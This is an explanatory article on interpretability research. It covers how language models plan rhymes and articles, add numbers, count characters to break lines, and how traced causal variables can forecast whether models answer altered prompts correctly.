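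The same model did appear to plan in some programming tasks. In one task, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which in Python requires the index 1. When the model was about to write the comma after the list's name, a feature for "1" was already active, although the index comes later in the line. Suppressing this feature made the model close the bracket instead, and the program failed its test.

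Nainani and colleagues examined 60 programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version of the model could solve. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and could not classify the rest. The base version, which lacks instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. In one failure, the base version had features for both the right continuation and a wrong one. The researchers reasoned that suppressing the features for the wrong continuation should fix the answer, and it did.

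They found no clear rule for when the model plans, so a forecaster who sees evidence of planning on one task can't tell whether to expect it on the next. The negative result for the couplet is also limited because the criteria test for a future *word*. If the model had settled on a rhyming sound but not yet on "habit", it might have had no feature that met them.

### Choosing "a" or "an"

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines latent planning by two causal conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to produce that word or concept more than one token later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for it. The definition is causal because decoding a future word from a model's activations is not enough to show planning. For example, a probe could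 easily predict the later outputs of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, but this task requires no planning.

For example, a model completing "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas". If removing that representation stops the model from outputting "Austin", the model meets the condition for forward planning. It is probably not planning backward, because "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

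English articles provide a simple test of backward planning. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model needs to know something about the noun before it can choose "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All of them usually wrote "a" when it was correct, but only the 14B model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The two smallest always chose "a". In a similar test with "is" and "are", the models below 14B could work out the number but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog", so they could find the planned word but did not always choose the verb to match it.

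Using attribution graphs, Hanna and Ameisen found features for words such as "accountant" that were active before the article "a" or "an". Setting these features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five in failed cases made the models much better at it. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, presumably because "a" is the default. Multiplying random features did not help.

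The planning features seem to influence the article partly through other features that select it. When the researchers changed the planning features while holding all other features fixed, the effects were much weaker. This suggests that the "accountant" features do not favour "an" merely because their output resembles that word's direction in the unembedding matrix. But adding the planning features elsewhere often made the model say the planned word without changing the article, so an active plan does not guarantee that the model will prepare for it.

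The 4B and 8B models had far fewer of these features active when they got "an" wrong than when they got it right. One could use this difference to forecast, before the model answers, which new prompts it will get wrong. A fair test would compare the forecast with one based only on the probability the model gives to "an".

### Do open models prepare for their rhymes?

Writing a couplet requires planning over a longer distance. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines on 43 topics, and the 14B model completed about 60% of them with an exact rhyme. In the larger models, they traced a circuit that acts mostly near the end of the second line. Features for the approaching end of a line cause attention heads to attend back to the end of the first line and copy information about its sound. These models often represent a rhyme such as "-ayed" with separate features for its vowel and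 its final consonant, rather than a feature for a particular word.

When the researchers weakened the rhyme features at the end of the first line and injected those of another rhyme, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers took the lines written with and without the injection, removed the last word from each, and had the model complete them while still injecting the new rhyme. If the model had chosen the earlier words to set up the new rhyme, the lines written with the injection should have ended in that rhyme more often than the original lines. Both did so about equally often, so there was little sign of backward planning.

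Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reach a different conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They call implicit planning a universal mechanism. Instead of training transcoders, they average a model's activations over 85 first lines for each of two rhyme families and use the difference as a steering vector:

$$v = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{target}} - \bar{x}_{\text{source}}).$$

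Adding $v$ at the last word of the first line made most models produce the target rhyme about as often as they normally rhyme. In a couplet about a brick house, steering Gemma-2-9B from "-ick" to "-ain" changed the end of the second line from "enduring every trick" to "enduring sun and rain".

To test whether the second line prepared for its rhyme, the researchers removed the first line and the second line's final word, then had the model fill in the missing word. The remaining text, "And stood for years, enduring every", doesn't state that the word should rhyme with "brick". If the line had prepared for that rhyme, the model should still choose an "-ick" word more often than chance. All the models chose words from the original rhyme family more often than chance, and lines steered toward a new rhyme led to that rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs.

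The two tests have opposite weaknesses. The test by Hanna and Ameisen keeps the rhyme injection on while the model fills in the last word, which could hide a small benefit from the wording. The test by Maar and colleagues could overstate planning, because a model that ends its line wherever a rhyming word happens to fit would also beat chance.

I think the results are consistent if most of the preparation is slight and comes late in the line. Hanna and Ameisen found a few features in the larger Qwen models that set up short phrases such as "in the night". In Gemma-2-9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four couplets, usually towards the end of the line. They also found it much harder to steer towards a particular word than towards a rhyme family. When the choice was between "light" and "night", steering changed the probability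 of a word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. In Haiku, by contrast, injecting a single word could reshape a whole line.

The studies' findings on "a" and "an" also seem to conflict. Maar and colleagues could steer all 23 models between answers such as "an elephant" and "a whale", and the article usually shifted before the noun appeared. The smallest Qwen models in the other study never wrote "an". One reason may be that Maar and colleagues began each prompt with two worked answers, "a bicycle" and "an airplane", which show the model that the article varies. Steering can also make "an" more common without making the model choose it correctly on its own.

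Hanna and Ameisen suggest why planning might develop late. During pretraining, the text always supplies the correct next word, whatever the model would have written. If the model fails to predict "an", the text still provides it, and "accountant" becomes easy to predict.

### What the line break contains and what the model uses

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested directly whether models use the rhyme information at the line break. They studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They used probes to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break, about eight tokens before the model wrote it. On ordinary text, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. On couplets, probes in the largest model of each family did well, and did better at the line break than at any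 position in the second line.

They then used activation patching on pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word of the first line, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They copied activations from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, either at the last word or at the line break, and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". The table gives the results of copying activations at all layers at once in four models.

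| Model | New rhyme after copying the last word | New rhyme after copying the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Copying the line break had a clear effect only in Gemma-3-27B. In the ten models not in the table, it produced the new rhyme at most 7% of the time. The models other than Gemma-3-27B appear to use the earlier rhyme word itself as they write, even when the line break contains the same information.

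For an ordinary couplet, a probe at the line break can predict the rhyme whether or not the model uses the information the probe reads. In the patched runs, the prediction can be wrong if the model doesn't use that information. A probe at the copied line break in Qwen3-32B should predict a rhyme with "fear", but the model still rhymes with "fright".

In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui also copied one layer at a time. The rhyme depends on the last word up to about layer 30 and then on the line break, where the effect peaks at 63% at layer 33. They traced the transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 that read from the rhyme word at the line break. Copying only what these heads move from the rhyme word to the line break produced the new rhyme in 57% of completions, while random sets of heads had no effect. These results come from five pairs of prompts, and the peak effect varied from 40%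 to 90% between pairs.

However, the model does not strictly need the line break. Gemma-3-27B still rhymed and planned well when Maar and colleagues stopped it from attending to the line break alone or to the last word alone, but blocking both largely prevented it from rhyming. Each position can evidently back up the other, like the backup heads that take over after an ablation.

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) injected rhymes into two still smaller models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, and found that only one position worked, as in Haiku. A correction in July 2026 clarified that this position is the final token of the prompt, and that the same intervention at the line break has no effect. In the worked example, the prompt stopped just before the rhyming word, so the injection changed the very next token. Despite its similarity to the Haiku result, this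 finding shows only where the rhyme can be altered and is not evidence that the model had chosen it in advance.

A model's size and family don't determine where it stores a rhyme, either. Maar and colleagues could steer Gemma-2-9B strongly at the line break, but copying the activations at that position has no effect in the larger Gemma-3-12B or in Llama-3.1-70B. A prediction that other models work like Haiku would have been right for Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B but wrong for the other 13 models that Ma and Rui tested.

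## Adding numbers and breaking lines: mechanisms tested on new text

Unlike a couplet, a sum has only one right answer. Lindsey and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and recorded how active each feature was on every one. This let them label addition features much more precisely than features for words like "rabbit".

### Two paths to 95

The attribution graph for 36 + 59 has two main parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer. In this path, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. The other works out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

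The feature for the pair 6 and 9 acts like one entry in a memorized table of one-digit sums. The network needs such entries because a feature adds up its inputs and becomes active only if the total passes a threshold. If a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because its totals for the first two sums add up to the same amount as its totals for the last two. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers.

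When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. That explanation would predict mistakes in carrying, but the graph implies different ones. If the estimate of size is off by more than five, the answer should have the right last digit but be wrong by ten. If the last-digit path fails, the answer should be about the right size but end in the wrong digit.

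Anthropic's researchers produced an error of the second kind by suppressing the features for a number ending in 6. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The mechanism correctly predicted that the last digit would change in both cases, but it predicted the new digit correctly only in the first.

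### Sums without a plus sign

The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical observations, it was active where the model had to predict the minute an observation ended. Earlier observations had lasted 38 or 39 minutes and this one began at minute 6, so it should end at about minute 45. Another text was a table of costs that rose by about 9,000 per row, where 26,880 was followed by a figure beginning with 35.

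A third text cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the year of publication came next. Lindsey and colleagues knew from ordinary sums that the feature helps add numbers ending in 6 and 9, so they could look for such numbers here. The journal published its first volume in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus the volume number, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. To check that the model was adding rather than recalling a memorized citation, they replaced the feature with the one for numbers ending in 9 and 9, which should make the year end in 8. The model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

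A label derived from bare sums therefore correctly predicted the effect of an intervention on a very different kind of text. However, Lindsey and colleagues found these texts by looking for places where the feature was active, so they can't show how often Haiku adds such numbers in some other way. They also don't know how the model recognizes that a citation calls for addition. An active addition feature doesn't determine the output alone. In the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 favour the answer 9, but other features respond to the type of expression and help the model reach 27.

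### Many partial rules, or one method?

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already found something similar in open models, including Llama 3 8B. For a prompt such as "226 − 68 =", a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough. Most of them follow simple rules. For example, one neuron activates when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. No single rule gives 158, but many of them each raise its score slightly. This "bag of heuristics" is close to what Hobbhahn and Peigné expected to find in language models generally.

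Nikankin and colleagues tested the account by disabling all the neurons that follow a given rule. Accuracy fell by 29 points on average, from about 95%, on sums to which the rule applies, and it fell less on other sums. So the rules predict fairly well where accuracy will fall most when neurons are disabled. They are less useful for predicting which sums the intact model gets wrong. Those sums had more applicable neurons on average than the sums it got right, but the neurons' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker. Measuring that push requires running the model on the sum.

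Partial rules should also break when a sum takes an unfamiliar form. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) mentions models that are good at ordinary addition but did poorly with unfamiliar symbols or gave different answers when the two numbers were swapped. Familiar rewordings seem to cause less trouble. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared sums written in symbols, words and code in three Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and found that neurons shared across the three forms mostly followed the same broad kind of rule in each.

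*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) proposes a more orderly computation, in which models represent numbers on a helix and add them by rotation, like adding hours on a clock. On a ten-hour clock, the hand is at 6 after 36 hours, and moving it forward another 59 hours brings it to 5. This agrees with Haiku's last-digit path, so the two descriptions may partly concern the same computation.

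Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found largely separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits. They ran a model on 347 + 231 (578) but replaced the activations of the units neurons with those from 261 + 512 (773). If the groups work independently, the answer should be 573. In Llama 3 8B, copying activations changed only the intended digit of the top answer in 51% of trials for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. Copying activations from a sum that carries a 1 usually changed the intended digit without adding the carry to the next digit, so the model seems to handle carries elsewhere.

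This account predicts answers with a single wrong digit, in any position. When Llama 3 8B adds seven numbers, its wrong answers tend to differ from the right one in about one digit, even when that makes them wrong by hundreds. The digit groups may also explain some of the partial rules. Baeumel and colleagues found a neuron for even results among the units neurons and one for results from 900 to 999 among the hundreds neurons. But together the groups include about 60% of the MLP neurons in the layers studied, so they are far less specific than the 200 neurons per layer that Nikankin and colleagues identified.

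### Predicting which sums will fail

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) contains the clearest forecast about unmodified models. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B write numbers one digit at a time from the left, so they must choose the hundreds digit before the others. Just before the models wrote it, probes could read the answer's tens digit fairly well but its units digit poorly. This suggested the models look only one digit ahead.

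If language models look only one digit ahead when they add, they should struggle whenever the tens digits add up to 9. In 147 + 255, the 4 and 5 make 9, so whether the tens produce a carry depends on the units. A model that doesn't look as far as the units when it writes the first digit has to guess between 3 and the correct digit, 4. Baeumel and colleagues wrote 100 sums of each of five kinds to test this.

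| Example | Tens digits add up to | Carry into the hundreds, judged from the tens alone | First digit written by the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 231 + 124 | 5 | None | Reliable |
| 236 + 125 | 5 | None | Reliable |
| 252 + 163 | 11 | 1 | Reliable |
| 246 + 155 | 9 | Uncertain | Error-prone |
| 256 + 142 | 9 | Uncertain | Error-prone |

The last row is the most informative because the sum 256 + 142 involves no carrying. If carrying were the models' only difficulty, we would expect them to get it right.

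Baeumel and colleagues also calculated that this method should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to the measured 94.6% to 98.0%. But they treated all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely, so the match is less impressive than it looks. The most common sum is 9, which comes from 10 of the 100 possible pairs, so a method that guesses in those cases should be right about 95% of the time. The models mostly did a little better, which suggests that they have some information about the units. The forecast of where the models fail doesn't depend on this calculation, but it may not apply to newer models, which could look further ahead, or to models like Llama 3, which writes a three-digit answer as a single token.

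### Counting characters in a line

Line breaking also involves arithmetic, on character counts that the text doesn't give. In documents with a fixed line width, such as old emails, a model has to predict when a line will end, but it receives tokens, which don't show how many characters they contain. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In its main example, lines have up to 50 characters, and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs nine more, including the space, so the model should start a new line, whereas a shorter word such as "tin" would fit.

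The model estimates the character count with several attention heads in the first two layers. One head attends to the previous line break for about the first four tokens of a line, and its output then indicates a short line. Later in the line, it spreads its attention over recent tokens, and its output indicates about 40 characters, adjusted for whether those tokens are long or short. Other heads do the same over different ranges. The combined estimate from 11 heads accounts for 97% of the variation in the true count.

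The model represents the character count as a position on a curve in about six dimensions of the residual stream. Ten features mark overlapping stretches of the curve, such as 35 to 55 characters. When Gurnee and colleagues removed these dimensions, the model got much worse at predicting line breaks and hardly worse at predicting anything else. Changing the position on the curve also changed whether the model ended the line before "aluminum".

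A curve is useful because the model has to compare the count with the line width, which it represents in a similar way at each line break. Suppose, as a simplification, that both lie on a circle, with a count $c$ at angle $\theta c$ and a width $w$ at angle $\theta w$. If an attention head rotates the count forward by $\varepsilon$ characters before comparing the two, its match score is

$$\cos\bigl(\theta(w - c - \varepsilon)\bigr),$$

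which is highest when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters are left, whatever the width. If the model represented both as distances along a straight line, the score would be proportional to $c \times w$. It would keep rising as the line got longer and could not signal that the end was near.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Haiku that do this with different values of $\varepsilon$. A single head cannot distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several together can. After finding the first head, the researchers correctly predicted that the model would need others.

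Finally, the model compares the remaining space with the length $n$ of the next word it predicts, and ends the line if $w - c < n$. Late in the network, it represents the two quantities along nearly perpendicular directions, so a single flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, a boundary calculated from average activations predicted line breaks with an AUC-ROC of 0.91.

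Two later projects looked for the same structure in other models. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* finds that, in a small transformer, the counting curve appears at about the same time as accurate line breaking, and that removing the curve early in training has no effect. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line breaks.

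### Building an input that should fail

The counting heads need to locate the start of the line. Gurnee and colleagues found that in other kinds of text, some of these heads attend to "@@" instead of the previous line break. Records of code changes use "@@" as a separator, so it may make sense to start counting from it there, but inserting "@@" in ordinary prose should disrupt the count.

The researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the length of the line. As predicted, the heads attended to the symbols as well as to the line break, and the model no longer predicted a new line, to which it had previously given a probability of 79%. They then tried 180 other pairs of characters in the same places. Most lowered the probability somewhat but left a new line as the most likely next token. A few, including ">>" and "}}", disrupted the prediction badly. Most of these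 also come from code, and the pairs that drew more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt the prediction more.

This is stronger evidence than the good fit to ordinary text. In ordinary prose, a line with more characters also has more tokens, words and vowels, so a model could predict line breaks fairly well by tracking any of these, and many accounts of the mechanism would fit equally well. Inserting "@@" distinguishes these accounts, because the true length stays the same and an accurate character counter would still end the line. The traced mechanism predicts an error instead, so the experiment could have proved it wrong.

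Another possible explanation is that "@@" makes the text look like code, where lines end for other reasons. A further experiment counts against this, because inserting the symbols also changed the model's answer when the researchers asked it directly which of two pieces of text was shorter. Forcing the heads to attend only to the line break while leaving "@@" in the prompt would be a more direct test.

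The researchers also predicted only that the count would go wrong, not by how many characters or how often it would in other prompts. A tester who knew nothing about the heads could have found ">>" and "}}" by trying random pairs of characters, as the comparison with 180 pairs in effect did, but the researchers knew from tracing what to try first and why it would work.

Correctly predicting one failure doesn't show that the account holds for every document. Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how Haiku combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one width, or how it handles a next word that spans several tokens. Their account therefore gives no clear prediction for a document whose line width changes halfway through.

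## Predicting whether an answer to an altered question will be right

Inserting "@@" tested one prediction about one kind of prompt. A practical forecasting method has to predict which of many new prompts the model will answer correctly. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried this on five tasks in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They located variables that a model uses when it answers correctly, changed the wording or format of the questions, and tested whether they could still use those variables to tell right answers from wrong ones.

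In the experiments, in-distribution prompts use the format in which the researchers located the variables, and out-of-distribution prompts are altered versions of them. Some altered prompts may well resemble the model's training data.

### Two checks on a price

One of the tasks uses prompts such as "Does the following item cost between $5 and $10? Item: $7." An obvious way to answer is to check whether the item costs more than the lower bound and less than the upper bound, and to say "yes" only if both checks pass:

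$$\text{answer} = [\text{item} > \text{lower}] \wedge [\text{item} < \text{upper}].$$

Huang and colleagues call a description like this a high-level causal model. It is causal because it covers interventions as well as ordinary inputs. For example, switching the lower check from pass to fail would make the answer "no", whatever the prices. The network is also a causal model, but its variables are neurons, and there are far too many to follow. Causal abstraction is the theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarizes a detailed one. In the price task, the formula correctly summarizes the network only if the network contains something that behaves like each check, so that changing it changes the answer as the formula implies.

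Correct answers alone don't establish this. A better test is to exchange one check between two prompts.

| Prompt | Above the lower bound? | Below the upper bound? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: between $8 and $12, item $5 | No | Yes | No |
| Second: between $3 and $6, item $9 | Yes | No | No |
| First, with the lower check copied from the second | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The answer to both prompts is "no", but the exchange should produce "yes". Copying a representation of the second prompt's answer would give "no" again, so a "yes" is evidence that the researchers have found the check itself.

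### Searching for a check in the activations

A check may be spread over many of the numbers in the residual stream, in which case no single neuron corresponds to it. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, therefore looks for a subspace, a small set of directions in the activations. Let $r_{\text{base}}$ be the activations in the run that the researchers want to change, and $r_{\text{src}}$ those in the run they copy from. The rows of the matrix $Q$ are perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace. The exchange, called an interchange intervention, is activation patching restricted to this subspace. It replaces $r_{\text{base}}$ with

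$$r_{\text{inv}} = (I - Q^{\top}Q)\,r_{\text{base}} + Q^{\top}Q\,r_{\text{src}}.$$

The first term keeps the part of the base run's activations that lies outside the subspace, and the second adds the part of the source run's activations that lies inside it. Suppose the activations are just two numbers, (5, 0) in the base run and (0, 10) in the source run, and the subspace is the single direction (0.6, 0.8). The base's component along that direction is 3 and the source's is 8, so the exchange moves the base five units along it, to (8, 4). Both numbers change, but the base's component in the perpendicular direction stays the same.

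To find $Q$, the researchers need many pairs of prompts. For each pair, the high-level model supplies the answer that should follow the exchange, $y_i$. Training then adjusts $Q$, but not the network's own weights, to make these answers more probable:

$$\ell_Q = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p\bigl(y_i \mid \text{base prompt } i \text{ after the exchange}\bigr).$$

Huang and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used 10,000 pairs of prompts that the model had answered correctly. In the price task, they located the lower check in layers 8 to 10 and the upper check in layers 11 and 12, both at the whole-number part of the item's price. They also noticed that the model may skip the upper check if the lower one has failed.

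The standard measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of exchanges after which the model gives the expected answer. A high IIA shows that the subspace can control the answer, but researchers dispute whether it proves that the model normally uses the subspace to compute the answer.

### Turning the checks into a forecast

Both of the paper's predictors are based on the assumption that a model that solves familiar prompts by computing certain variables is more likely to answer an altered prompt correctly if it computes those variables for that prompt too.

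The first predictor, counterfactual simulation, transplants a variable from the new prompt into verified prompts, familiar ones that the model is known to answer correctly. Suppose the new prompt has lira signs instead of dollar signs, with bounds of 4 and 9 and an item that costs 6, and the model answers "yes". If it got there by the two checks, both must have passed. The researchers store the part of the activations that should contain the lower check and insert it into a verified prompt in which only the lower check fails. The answer there should switch to "yes". In a verified prompt in which only the upper check fails, the same insertion should leave the answer at "no". They repeat this with $k$ verified prompts and count how often the expected answer follows:

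$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{1}\bigl[\text{answer}_i = \text{expected answer}_i\bigr].$$

If 15 of 20 insertions work, the score is 0.75. They test the upper check in the same way. A low score suggests that the model reached its "yes" in some other way, or that its lower check gave an unclear result.

The verified prompts differ in their prices and incidental details, which could also influence the answer. Averaging over many prompts estimates how reliably the variable determines the answer across these differences. If $V$ is the variable, $Y$ the answer and $B$ the background, the average estimates $P(Y \mid V) = \mathbb{E}_B[P(Y \mid V, B)]$. A second version of the method uses the probabilities of the first few output tokens instead of reading the answers.

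The other predictor, value probing, requires no transplants. The researchers train a linear classifier on verified prompts to predict from the subspace whether a check passed or failed. On a new prompt, the score is the higher of the classifier's two probabilities. If the classifier gives "pass" 97%, the score is 0.97 and the answer is probably right. If it gives 55%, the variable is close to the boundary between its two values, and the answer is doubtful.

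Value probing can give a high score to a wrong answer, because a model can clearly represent a wrong value, such as when it firmly represents 6 lira as less than 4 lira. Counterfactual simulation detects this kind of error if the researchers derive the expected value from the prompt instead of from the model's answer. But in the price task, anyone who can do that can also calculate the right answer, so they don't need a forecast.

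Once the researchers have located the variable, neither method needs examples of wrong answers, which can be rare and hard to collect. An ordinary correctness probe needs them because it learns directly to separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Ten ways to alter a prompt

Huang and colleagues tested the predictors on two alterations of each task. They gave the price prompts a new currency sign or typos such as "b/t" for "between". In the second task, the model has to pick out the one name in a sentence that does not repeat, and the alterations were Chinese names and a rephrased question. In the third, the model has to name a city's country, given an example, and the researchers either wrote part of the prompt in Japanese or used two example cities from the same country. The fourth is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The researchers relabelled the options "Alfa",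 "Bravo" and so on, or added a false option that reads "The correct answer is A". In the last task, the model is instructed to pretend that it doesn't know the Harry Potter books, and the right response to a passage from one is not to identify it. The alterations were longer passages and a rephrased question.

The researchers deliberately chose alterations that made the model less accurate. Its accuracy fell from 96% to 91% with the new currency sign and from 98% to 71% on the rephrased question about names. They then balanced each test set so that half the answers were right and half were wrong.

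On ordinary price prompts, a correctness probe at the last token of the prompt did better than counterfactual simulation, with an AUC-ROC of 0.955 against 0.907. When the currency changed, the probe fell to 0.627 and counterfactual simulation only to 0.856, so a comparison on ordinary prompts alone would have favoured the method that did worse on the altered ones.

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten alterations, and it improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier baselines. The table gives results for seven of the ten. The confidence column shows the best of four ways of scoring the model's output probabilities.

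| Alteration | Confidence | Probe at last token | Same probe on causal variable | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: new currency sign | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Names: Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities: Japanese template | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Cities: two examples from one country | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
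| MMLU: false option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter: longer passage | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Harry Potter: rephrased question | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Comparing the two probe columns separates the effect of the probe's location from the effect of the transplant. Moving the same probe to a causal variable helped with names and cities, but raised the result on the price task only from 0.63 to 0.69. Most of the gain on that task came from transplanting the variable into other prompts. In MMLU and the Harry Potter task, the causal variable is already at the last token, so moving the probe makes almost no difference.

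The price result also depends on how the researchers score the transplants. The model often writes an explanation before its final answer. The version that extracts the final "yes" or "no" scored 0.86, while the version based on the first tokens scored 0.62, no better than the simple probe.

Confidence did better than counterfactual simulation on the longer Harry Potter passages (0.93 against 0.86) and on unaltered MMLU questions (0.810 against 0.785). Huang and colleagues attribute the MMLU result to how little their high-level model covers. Its questions on law and algebra share only the multiple-choice format, so the traced variable is the position of the chosen option and includes nothing about the subject matter.

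Value probing was usually weaker than counterfactual simulation and sometimes weaker than confidence. With Chinese names, it scored 0.61, while counterfactual simulation with the same variable was nearly perfect.

The city task also shows that counterfactual simulation's advantage over confidence scores grows with the size of the alteration. When both example cities were in Vietnam, the model's accuracy barely changed, and the best confidence score predicted correctness as well (0.933) as counterfactual simulation did (0.932). Under mild changes, therefore, tracing the variable was no better than using a score the model produces anyway. When both cities were in Suriname, accuracy fell from 90% to 72%, and the best confidence score fell to 0.739 while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931.

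### The price of the method

Counterfactual simulation takes about $Nk$ forward passes to repeat an answer of $N$ tokens in $k$ verified prompts. Huang and colleagues read up to 98 tokens of each price answer, so a test with 16 verified prompts would need up to 1,568 passes for one forecast. They did not run the method on a 70-billion-parameter model because it took too much computation. Value probing avoids the extra runs and can read the variable from the prompt before the model answers.

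The larger obstacle is that someone has to propose the high-level model before the search can begin. Huang and colleagues took theirs from earlier studies that had traced these tasks. They argue that partial knowledge is enough, as in MMLU, and that automated tools may soon propose candidate variables. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) removes a smaller obstacle, which is that DAS usually needs a curated list of prompt pairs with known answers. It finds that careful pairing helps little on its own and that a larger pool of prompts to copy from can make up for its absence.

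A high IIA does not guarantee a good forecast either. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, forecasts improved as IIA rose, but this pattern no longer held once IIA approached 1. Some early-layer variables controlled the answer almost perfectly but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it later makes a mistake.

### A second test, on computer programs

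*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) applied both predictors to a task closer to everyday use. Two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and then answered "Yes" or "No" to whether each program was correct. Both models' judgements were mediocre, with balanced accuracies between 57% and 74%. The paper tested whether the predictors could identify which judgements to trust, first in a programming language the predictors had not been trained on and then on a different set of programming problems.

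The high-level model has a single variable, the language model's internal verdict, and DAS searched for a six-dimensional subspace that carries this verdict from one program to another. When the language changed, the two causal methods, value probing and counterfactual simulation, both averaged 0.73 on Qwen3-Coder, compared with 0.67 for an ordinary probe and 0.64 for confidence. Averaged over language pairs, value probing beat the best non-causal method for each pair by 0.04. On gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly ahead.

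Predicting across problem sets was harder. Predictors trained on competition-style problems and tested on practical tasks that call software libraries scored between 0.45 and 0.49 on Qwen3-Coder, slightly worse than guessing and worse than confidence (0.55). When the training and test sets were swapped, the two causal methods reached 0.68 and 0.70 and the ordinary probe stayed near chance, but confidence scored 0.67 without any training.

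Campos and colleagues also found that the subspace's small size did not explain its success on Qwen3-Coder. Under a change of language, random six-dimensional subspaces at the same layer scored 0.48 to 0.61, while the learned one scored 0.70 to 0.75. But on gpt-oss, at the layers where exchanges worked best (IIA above 0.9), the learned subspace predicted no better than random ones, so it controlled the model's answer about a program without indicating whether the answer was right.

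Much of what the predictors detected was problem difficulty. With the language changed, the trained methods scored about 0.62 on Qwen3-Coder when they compared verdicts on programs written for the same problem. They are therefore more useful for deciding which problems need a proper test than which of several programs to keep.

These results are weaker than the original one, but the task is also less favourable. The price question has a known two-step solution, whereas a researcher could not write down in advance a single method for judging whether a program is correct. Campos and colleagues traced a variable that was only the last step of that judgement.

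### Olympiad problems in altered form

The AIMO Interpretability Challenge, a 2026 competition, sets a harder forecasting problem than the price experiments, in which the forecaster has the altered question and the model's answer to it. In the challenge, the forecaster gets the original problem and a model that solves it, and has to predict whether the model would also solve altered versions. The challenge grew out of the AI Mathematical Olympiad, in which AI systems compete to solve olympiad-style problems.

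*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for 150 training problems and 30 unpublished problems for the final test, each paired with several models. For each problem, mathematicians write a template with blanks for the numbers and a short program that computes the answer. In one geometry problem, the blanks are the lengths of a triangle's three sides, and the program calculates the requested length in seven steps. The organizers can then generate as many variants as they need and check the answers automatically.

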